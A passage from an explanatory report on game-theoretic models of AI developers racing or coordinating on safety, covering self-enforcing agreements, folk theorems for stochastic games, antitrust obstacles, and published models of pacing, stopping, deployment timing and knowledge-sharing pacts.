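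This standard is weaker than a penalty above 1.08 because mutual cutting remains an equilibrium no matter how long restrictions last. The longer restriction also imposes the same loss on developers whether they complied or cut.

### An agreement that developers enforce themselves

The developers may be able to uphold the standard without a regulator. Suppose the recovery probability is again 0.5 and there are no fines, but the developers can now remember the past. They follow a version of grim trigger in which they comply until somebody detects a violation, and from then on cut whenever deployment is open.

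Let p be the probability that both developers learn of a violation before the next period. Consider a developer that cuts once and then returns to the plan. If nobody detects it, its expected value at the start of the next period is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 24.55 = 28.91.

If somebody does, mutual cutting follows. Open is then worth 6.04 and Restricted 4.95, so the expected value is

0.8 × 6.04 + 0.2 × 4.95 = 5.82.

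Detection therefore costs the developer 0.9 × (28.91 − 5.82) = 20.78 in present value. Cutting undetected gains 1.02, so the developer complies if

p × 20.78 ≥ 1.02,

which requires p to be at least 4.9 per cent.

The threat is credible because mutual cutting is itself an equilibrium. It is also the harshest threat available, because a developer that always cuts earns at least 6.04 from Open onward, whatever its rival does, and no punishment can reduce its payoff below that. In effect, the developers threaten each other with a fine of 20.78, about twice the fine a regulator with a 10 per cent detection rate would need. But if they carry out the threat, the innocent developer loses as much as the guilty one.

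A small legal penalty makes the agreement easier to sustain. An expected penalty of 0.5 per violation would have no effect by itself, but it lowers the required detection probability to 2.2 per cent. The penalty reduces the gain from cutting and makes mutual cutting less attractive as a fallback.

The methods for finding stationary equilibria can't find this plan in the two-state game, because the developers' actions depend on more than the state. They can find it if the modeller adds to the state a record of whether the agreement is intact, which gives four states. Maskin and Tirole's rule would exclude this record, since it affects no payoff or transition probability. A modeller who adds it is assuming in advance that the developers might base their behaviour on it.

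### Why 4.9 per cent is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that nobody reports a violation that didn't happen. Suppose audits falsely report one in 5 per cent of the periods in which both developers comply. The agreement then lasts 20 periods on average before a false report ends it, and Open is worth 22.57 instead of 30. The developers also have less to protect, so the chance of a report when one of them cuts must now be at least 14 per cent. If the false report rate is only 1 per cent, the minimum is 6.7 per cent, which is still higher than with no false reports.

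Retaliation must also continue even when both developers would gain from ending it. Once both are cutting, agreeing to start again would raise the value of Open from 6.04 to 30 for each of them. If they expect to forgive each other at once, detection carries no penalty and the agreement fails. If each period of retaliation has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, so that retaliation lasts two periods on average, the minimum detection probability rises to 22.5 per cent.

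Patience matters just as much. The chance of detecting a violation must be at least 13.7 per cent at δ = 0.8 and about 50 per cent at δ = 0.6. Below a δ of about 0.465, this plan fails even if the developers detect every violation. A developer that urgently needs to raise money or expects the contest to end soon may have a δ below these levels.

The calculation leaves out what developers can infer from a restriction. In the example, incidents never happen when both developers comply, so a restriction proves that at least one of them cut. If the developers retaliated after every restriction, cutting once would be worth only 27.49, and they would need no audits. In reality, careful developers can have incidents too, so this plan would sometimes trigger retaliation when nobody had cut.

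### Who learns of a violation

Retaliation works only if the rival learns about the violation. An audit that only the company's own board sees doesn't raise p. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, as Gan notes, and this weakens it as a basis for self-enforcement. However, the signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could agree there on what to disclose.

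In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed first embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In the model, embedded evaluators raise p if they report their findings to the other companies or the public, but raise F instead if they report to a regulator that can impose fines.

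Companies already exchange some information. Felstead cites a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, and an information-sharing arrangement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025. Few details of the arrangement are public, so a modeller would have to assume a value for p and check how the results change as p varies.

### Folk theorems for stochastic games

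The agreement between A and B illustrates the folk theorems for repeated games. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the most it can secure when everyone else tries to keep its payoff as low as possible. The theorems are called "folk" theorems because game theorists knew the first one before anyone published it.

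Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to games with states. According to Peski and Wiseman's summary, in games with finitely many states where everyone observes all past actions, patient players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minmax. States make the proof harder because a deviation can change the payoffs available later as well as today.

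Two later papers, both published in 2011, allow for imperfect public monitoring, in which players see the state and a public signal, such as an audit report, but not each other's actions. They are Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, and Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, to give the date of its first version. Apart from patience, the version by Hörner and colleagues requires that:

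- the long-run feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs don't depend on the starting state;
- the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has a non-empty interior, which with two players means it has an area and is not just a line;
- each action a player could take produces a distinguishable pattern in the next state and the public signal;
- for each pair of players, there is some way of playing at which the evidence distinguishes one player's deviations from the other's.

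Dutta's theorem needs the first two conditions but not the last two, since everyone sees who did what.

The two-developer example meets the first condition because play can always return from Restricted to Open. For the second, payoffs are averages per period for very patient developers. When both always cut, deployment is open in five ninths of periods and each developer earns 1 when it is open, so the minmax is 0.56. When both comply, each averages 3. When only A cuts, A averages 3.57 and B averages 0. These three payoff pairs do not lie on one line, so the feasible payoffs fill an area.

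The third condition also holds, even without audits. Each additional developer that cuts raises the probability of a restriction by 20 percentage points, so the next state carries information about each developer's choice. The fourth condition fails because a cut by A raises that probability by the same amount as a cut by B. Audits that identify the violator would make the fourth condition hold.

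Grim trigger punishes both developers, so it works without identifying the violator. But when the evidence is unreliable, both lose future profits after every false alarm. Identifying a suspected violator lets the agreement shift future profits from that developer to its rival instead.

Hörner and colleagues use a small two-player game to show when observing the state alone is enough to sustain cooperation. Each player acts only in its own state, and the other player observes only the state, not the action or any other signal. The acting player can choose an action that gives both players 1, or a generous one that gives itself 0 and the other player 3. If both actions lead to the next state with the same probabilities, the players cannot reward generosity, and the only equilibrium payoff is 1 each. If the probabilities differ, the folk theorem applies, and sufficiently patient players can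 approach an average of 1.5 each.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto require more informative monitoring. Under their rank conditions, the public signals must reveal deviations even when the next state is already known. It must also be possible to move between the states whatever pure actions the players choose. The example violates this second requirement, since mutual compliance never leads to a restriction. In their proof, the players follow simple state-based strategies until the state returns to where it started, and the signals observed along the way determine each player's payoffs from then on.

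Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem covers irreducible games, in which no single player can prevent the game from reaching any given state, so it excludes games with permanent disasters. They point out that any one-period game is also the first period of a stochastic game with two states, one of which is absorbing, meaning the game never leaves it. If the prisoner's dilemma leads straight to such a state, neither player can punish the other later, so both cut however patient they are. A model in which cutting can permanently end the contest therefore needs its own analysis.

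Folk theorems also don't predict that developers will comply. The conditions that allow an average of 3 each also allow any average between 0.56 and 3. For example, patient developers could take turns cutting, for an average of 1.79 each. A standard with a sufficiently high penalty rules out such outcomes among stationary strategies. Letting strategies depend on past play adds possible outcomes without removing the bad ones.

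### Computing every equilibrium payoff

Folk theorems apply as δ approaches 1. For a fixed δ, such as 0.9, the modeller has to calculate which payoffs are possible, and *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* names several numerical methods for this. They build on a recursive idea by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, which works like value iteration but uses a set of payoffs in each state instead of a single value. When developers observe each other's actions, the basic procedure is:

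1. For each state, start with a set of payoff pairs large enough to include every equilibrium.
2. Keep a pair only if the developers can achieve it with some actions today and some promised pairs from the current sets for the next period. No developer may gain by deviating when the punishment is its lowest payoff in those sets.
3. Repeat until the sets stop shrinking.

Discarding pairs lowers the best rewards and weakens the worst punishments, so some pairs that survived one round fail in the next.

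*Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) speeds this up by combining policy iteration with value iteration. Its algorithms use policy iteration when a player strictly prefers the prescribed action, which makes the incentive constraint slack, and value iteration when the player is indifferent, which makes it bind. In the two-developer example with every violation detected, complying is worth 30 and cutting once is worth only 10.24, so the constraint on mutual compliance is slack.

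"Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring" shows how to compute the payoffs of pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibria. Its algorithms assume that everyone observes all actions and that the players can coordinate on a public random event such as a coin toss. The paper provides software and reports that, in preliminary simulations, the algorithms were significantly more efficient than existing methods. An analyst could use them to find the best and worst outcomes when audits catch every violation, but not when audits catch only 4.9 per cent. For imperfect public monitoring, Hörner and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the limit of the payoff set as δ approaches 1, provided the limit doesn't depend on the starting state.

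A calculation for three or more AI developers may only be able to approximate the payoff set, which is described by its corners. With two players and only one state, Abreu and Sannikov (2012) prove that the set has at most three times as many corners as there are combinations of actions, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has at most 12. With three players, the set can have infinitely many corners even with only one state, as Abreu and colleagues show with an example in their supplement.

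### The antitrust obstacle

Economists also use repeated and stochastic games to study collusion, in which firms keep prices high by threatening a price war. An agreement to comply with a safety standard has the same structure, since both need patient firms, a way to detect violations and a credible threat of punishment. Talks that help developers uphold a standard could also help them raise prices or divide up customers, so competition authorities might object.

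Felstead examines this problem under American law and identifies four possible concerns: restrictions on output, price fixing, market allocation, and the exchange of competitively sensitive information. A joint pause could count as a restriction on output, and sharing incident reports could count as an exchange of sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating even if a court would eventually approve. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws permit.

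In the model, this legal risk is a cost of keeping the agreement. Suppose that audits detect 10 per cent of violations and that, until the agreement breaks down, each developer faces an expected legal cost of K in every period of open deployment. Compliance then pays 3 − K per period, and the agreement survives only if K is at most 0.89. A legal cost of 0.9, or 30 per cent of income, would therefore end the agreement, even though the detection rate is twice what the agreement would need without that cost. Developers would not face this cost if the law imposed the same standard, because they would not have made an agreement with each other.

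Felstead proposes guidance from regulators and legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting activities receive a case-by-case assessment known as the rule of reason. His model supports treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he adds that it doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. He also cites a warning by the law firm Crowell & Moring that the companies' regular meetings under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord's commitments concern safety controls.

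## What published models of AI developers find

When developers A and B hold back, they do so because they fear losing income while a regulator halts deployment. In most published models of AI rivalry, developers instead risk a disaster that ends profits for all of them for good. Depending on the model, they can try to avoid it by slowing down, stopping permanently, waiting until they understand the technology better, or sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint.

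### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the state is the capabilities of two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms choose speeds from 0 to 1, and both face a common hazard whenever the more capable one is above the threshold. The hazard never falls as the distance grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival at Aⱼ earns

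exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

per unit of time, with α > β > 0. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, so if both advance at full speed, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. They can pace, which means moving at speed g and never facing any danger, or they can race at speed 1 forever. Relative to its initial profits, and with a discount rate of r, each firm's value is

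pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

where λ is the hazard, assumed constant for now. Growth in profits offsets discounting, while the hazard adds to it.

If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the effective hazard replaces λ. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3, and the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is then 0.9, although the actual hazard starts at 0 and passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time.

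Two cutoffs for the effective hazard separate three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and in no such equilibrium do firms that start level at the threshold pace forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
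|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If r = 3 represents a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years. The cutoffs then correspond to hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year.

Racing raises the growth rate of both firms' profits from 0.5 to 1, so both gain from racing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, neither firm would want an agreement to pace, even though racing forever makes a disaster certain in the end. Better monitoring can't help in this case. To want an agreement, the firms would have to bear some of the losses that a disaster imposes on everyone else.

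At 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if both then pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

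Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. It gives up growth of α(1 − g), which is 1 in the example, but avoids the hazard. Because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, a leader at the threshold can remove it by itself.

Developer A has no such power over the risk in the two-developer example. Suppose each developer that cuts adds p to the probability of a restriction, instead of 0.2. With the original recovery probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.9, mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium once p reaches about 0.14. Mutual cutting remains an equilibrium however large p is, because a developer that complies alone earns nothing and its rival can still cause a restriction. If complying alone earned 0.7, mutual cutting would stop being an equilibrium once p exceeded about 0.16. An upper cutoff therefore exists only if a developer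 that holds back alone still earns enough and lowers the risk enough.

Even under the pacing strategies, firms that start level and too far above the threshold race forever, because they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger while waiting for safety to catch up. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, they wait only if safety would take at most 0.12 units of time to catch up, or about four years on the scale above. Delaying an agreement may therefore make it fail, even if it would have held earlier.

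### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing over racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing and racing are both equilibria at g = 0.5. At g = 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, both below the hazard, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. At g = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 1.9, both above the hazard, and the firms race.

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this affects incentives less than the loss of racing's growth advantage does. However, if the hazard is proportional to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, this is true whenever the hazard is at most four times the distance.

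The discount rate r affects the cutoffs only if the hazard rises with the distance rather than staying constant. When it rises, the worst danger comes late in the race, and impatient firms give it little weight.

### What retaliation adds

The agreement between A and B needed a memory of past violations. Under grim trigger in the pacing game, both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. With the profit function above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. Memory doesn't extend the range because a firm that races gets ahead, so the state already shows who has raced.

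The result also covers more general profit functions, but each firm must then prefer pacing to racing at every capability level the firms will reach. An agreement can fail today because the firms foresee that one of them will prefer to race later.

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, a high enough discount rate r makes racing the only subgame perfect outcome for firms that start tied at the threshold. In the example, r plus the effective hazard must exceed 5, so the theorem does not apply at r = 3.

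Strategies that depend on history can also make the world less safe. If the hazard is constant and racing and pacing are both equilibria, sufficiently patient firms can take turns developing above the threshold. This requires r + λ < α, as when r = 1.2 and λ = 0.6. Both firms then earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some danger that pacing avoids.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. If r > α and g > 1/2, the bound holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium from a tie at the threshold. A firm that pauses leaves its rival alone at the frontier, and the rival has reason to be cautious because it would lose its own profits in a disaster. That caution also protects the firm that paused. Each firm is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff, which rules out equilibria so dangerous that they would yield less.

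### How long capabilities can stay hidden

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has built a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, which it keeps in the race that follows.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it is an equilibrium at every lag. Between the two, if the hazard also stays below (1 − g)α at every distance, there is a longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium. In the example, with a constant hazard, this longest lag is 0.04 units of time at a hazard of 0.55, 0.09 at 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. If a unit is 30 years, these are about 1.3, 2.6 and 18 years.

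On that scale, a lag of a few months matters only when the firms barely prefer pacing to racing. It matters more if they are less patient. If r = 3 means 50 per cent a year, a unit of time is six years, and the three limits fall to 3, 6 and 44 months. Outside evaluators who track internal progress and report it to the rival would shorten the lag.

These results use Nash equilibrium instead of subgame perfection, which makes the negative result stronger because below the lower cutoff the firms can't sustain pacing even with threats they would never carry out. Racing by both firms remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

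### A finite version of the pacing game

Time and capabilities are continuous in the pacing game, so the methods for finite games do not apply directly. Continuous time also means that a pair of strategies can allow more than one path. Suppose each firm's rule is to race except when its capability equals the threshold, where it moves at speed g. When the firms reach the threshold, staying on it and racing past it are both consistent with the rule. Fudenberg and Koh specify which paths a pair of strategies allows and value the strategies by the best of those paths.

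In discrete time this ambiguity disappears, because each action lasts a whole period. To build a finite version, a modeller would need to:

- replace the three state variables with two, the leader's distance from the threshold and the signed gap between the firms;
- divide profits by what a firm would earn if both were at the frontier, so that they stop growing without limit;
- choose a period length and a short list of speeds that includes g;
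- set the largest distance and gap allowed, and decide what happens there;
- add an absorbing state for the disaster.

With g = 1/2 and speeds of 0, 1/2 and 1, every move is a multiple of half the period length, so positions fall on the grid without rounding. If a period is 0.02 units of time, distances from −0.5 to 1 and gaps from −1 to 1 give about 30,000 states. The adjusted discount factor depends on the leader's speed and is at most about 0.96 when r = 3.

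As in the two-developer example, the equilibrium that value iteration reaches, if any, may depend on the starting guess, so the modeller should run it once from the racing values and once from the pacing values. The modeller should also test different period lengths, because the period length acts like a deployment lag.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that a firm that stops can never resume. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. The hazard comes only from development, so it vanishes once both firms have stopped. Each then keeps earning profits from the technology it has.

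If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, development ends between two points in every subgame perfect equilibrium. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop, and the upper point is where a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. No firm goes past the upper point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

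With profits of exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), the two points coincide, and development ends when the hazard reaches α. If α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 20 times the technology level, development ends at level 0.1, with a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster along the way. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would choose level 0.05, where the hazard equals α − β, and the chance of disaster would be 2.5 per cent. But if one firm stopped at 0.05, the other would continue, because its own profit growth of 2 would outweigh the hazard of 1.

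When firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long random lag, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough and payoffs meet a further condition, development always ends. It may still go past the upper point, because each firm wants to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

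A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this case with a constant hazard high enough that each firm would stop if its rival did. If the firms have little trust in each other's willingness to stop, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

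Faster detection has two opposite effects in this game. A firm that stops can expect its rival to notice sooner, but a firm also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, improving detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which firms stop immediately, though further improvement can restore it. In the pacing game, faster detection never makes pacing harder. A policymaker who wants to rely on transparency therefore needs to know whether firms can resume after slowing down.

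### Deploy now or learn more first

In the models described so far, progress is certain and only disasters are random. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two countries in which knowledge also grows by chance. It is a stochastic game in discrete time, and its state is the pair of the players' knowledge levels, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each player either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. But a player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

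A disaster costs both players 1, and losing the race costs e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them. Payoffs are not discounted. Knowledge never falls, and the race is decided as soon as a player reaches level 3, so the game can be solved backwards. Stafford and colleagues look for symmetric Markov perfect equilibria in pure strategies. When there are several, they select the one with the lowest chance of disaster.

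Their most surprising finding is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. The case in which both players are at level 2 shows why. Using numbers from one of their examples, let e be 0.3 and let each player have a 25 per cent chance of reaching level 3 after each period. There are two versions to deploy:

| Version | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 50% | 45% |
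| Full, at 20% risk | 20% | 5% | 75% |

If both players deploy the same version, one is chosen at random to try first, and the other gets a try only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. A player that deploys the more capable version always tries first.

When both developers choose the cautious version, each has an expected payoff of −0.224. Either could raise this to −0.214 by switching alone to the full version, so caution is not an equilibrium. Both choose the full version, whose own risk is 20 per cent, and each ends up with −0.329 and a 21 per cent total chance of disaster. If the full version's own risk were 22 per cent, switching would give −0.234, so both could stay cautious, and the total chance of disaster would be 8.7 per cent. Lowering the full version's risk from 22 to 20 per cent can therefore more than double the total chance of disaster.

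This depends on which equilibrium the players were in. At a risk of 22 per cent, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose the full version, and players in that equilibrium would benefit from the improvement. A shared standard that banned the full version would avoid the problem. At a risk of 20 per cent, it would cut the chance of disaster from 21 to 8.7 per cent and leave both players better off.

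Reducing enmity (e) never raises the danger in their model. If both players are at level 2 and wait, each has an even chance of losing eventually, so waiting is worth −e/2. A player who deploys the cautious version alone accepts a 5 per cent risk of disaster for a 45 per cent chance of winning at once. Waiting is therefore an equilibrium only if e is at most 0.2.

Stafford and colleagues also compare a close race with one that has a clear leader. A laggard at level 1 can deploy only the most capable version it knows, with the full risk of disaster. If it catches up, it can achieve the same capability more safely. Catching up therefore reduces the danger when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough that it would deploy even while behind. Otherwise the laggard waits until it has caught up to deploy, so catching up increases the danger. They prove this for certain ranges of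 the risks and the speed of progress, and their numerical calculations suggest it holds more widely.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, the laggard can also catch up through a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge if the laggard gives up research. The state is each side's stock of knowledge. In every period, each side decides whether to pay for research, which may bring a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner a permanent benefit. The more advanced side then decides how much knowledge to share. Each side values its knowledge more when the other side lacks it.

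Under the pact, the leader passes on one older piece of knowledge for each new discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader doesn't share or the laggard resumes research, both return to the race. This is grim trigger again, and the race that follows is itself an equilibrium. Stafford and Trager prove when a large gap is enough to end the race, but they rely partly on numerical calculations to show when the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

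In one example, the discount factor is 0.95. Research succeeds in 40 per cent of periods, and a tenth of discoveries lead to transformative AI, so a leader researching alone takes 25 periods on average. Losing the race lowers a developer's payoff by 4 in every later period. The pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to try to overtake if the gap is one, and the leader is safe enough to stop sharing if it is three or more. Higher stakes can make the pact possible. If losing lowers the payoff by only 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share.

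A developer that is far enough behind gives up without a pact, or accepts one, if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but the gap would then grow. Once the laggard was too far behind to compete, the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal or resume research while it still has a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to compete remains credible.

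Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive for some parameter values when the laggard can research in secret, and for others when the leader can hide its discoveries. They compare the pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. That history suggests such bargains are possible, though Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that civilian assistance sometimes made states more likely to pursue weapons.

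### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan tries to quantify the losses from competition among several laboratories. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them would have earned.

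With three laboratories, the main results are:

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research shares | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff. It is further from a ban than it looks, because compute doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, 0.06 per cent of a laboratory's compute is more than three times what it used for research at the start of the race.

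To explain the difference, Gan asks how large a reduction in cumulative hazard would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 per cent. For each of N racing laboratories, it is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is N times the discount rate because a laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second reflects the chance to take the prize from rivals. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points.

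The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two forces is removed first. If the contest is removed first, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory must first count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so neither order is the correct one. Gan also reports the average and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous takeoff.

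| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average | 65% | 44% |
| Uncounted hazard's share, average | 35% | 56% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets κ so that racing laboratories choose the assumed research share of 50 per cent. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't provide independent evidence that it is that strong. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, or a racing risk below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the assumed research share an equilibrium.

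Research shares are also fixed for the whole takeoff. A laboratory can't respond when a rival pulls ahead or slow down when its systems become more dangerous, even though three quarters of the hazard in the racing case falls in the last three months. The equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium in constant shares, not a Markov perfect equilibrium. A common rule that could vary with the state would do at least as well for the laboratories as the fixed one, and might need less delay.

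Within these limits, restraint by one laboratory reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one laboratory adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the racing risk only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories respond by putting 75 per cent into capability research. Adding a common rule on research would lower the risk to 4 per cent. A common rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave the risk at 47 per cent.

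If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take the full hazard of its research into account. Gan proves that the industry would then slow to the pace it would choose if laboratories coordinated. The proof assumes that publication is complete and immediate, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

### What simpler timing models add

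*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a model without changing states to isolate one choice, how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, which increases the danger if AGI arrives. Gan also finds that total risk rises with the number of laboratories in the cases he calculates, although each laboratory there brings its own compute. When he holds the hazard per laboratory fixed, each laboratory's research share can fall as others enter, but total risk still rises.

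Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below this size. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another.

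Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add learning from a rival's mistakes. Each of two firms can deploy its technology in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The firms' risks are correlated because their systems rely on similar methods. Deploying first brings a larger market share.

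This can make firms deploy too early or too late to maximise their joint profit. Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a launch earns 1 if it is safe and loses 5 if it is not. Launching first then loses 0.2 on average in that period. If both firms' technologies carry exactly the same risk, each would like the other to go first, because a firm that waits can see how its rival's launch turns out and follow only if it was safe. But if the first firm to launch keeps a large enough market share, both may launch immediately.

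Choi and colleagues find that as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms first deploy too early, then too little, and finally not at all, at which point not deploying also maximizes joint profit. Early deployment can also be one of several equilibria, in which each firm launches because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues suggest liability rules that align joint profits with the public interest, and direct regulation where competition still leads to early deployment. Withdrawing an unsafe technology only prevents further harm, and the first disaster may already be catastrophic for society. But the firm that deployed it bears only part of that harm, as liability, and its rival can still deploy in the second period, whereas a disaster in the pacing game permanently ends both firms' profits.

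The table compares the models by the features that a modeller would have to choose.

| Model | State | Actions | Equilibrium concept | Form of the standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing game | Two capabilities and a safety threshold | Speed from 0 to 1 | Markov perfect and subgame perfect; Nash with a lag | Stay at or below the threshold | Low risk leads to racing, high risk to pacing, and both are possible in between |
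| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Two technology levels and who has stopped | Continue or stop for good | Subgame perfect with immediate observation | Stop development | Rivals stop late, and slow detection can make them race forever |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two knowledge levels | Wait or deploy a chosen version | Symmetric Markov perfect, no mixed actions | None; a ban on the riskiest version would fit | Safer technology can raise total risk |
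| Stafford and Trager | Two stocks of knowledge | Research or not; share or not | Equilibrium with grim trigger | Laggard gives up research and receives knowledge | The pact may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large |
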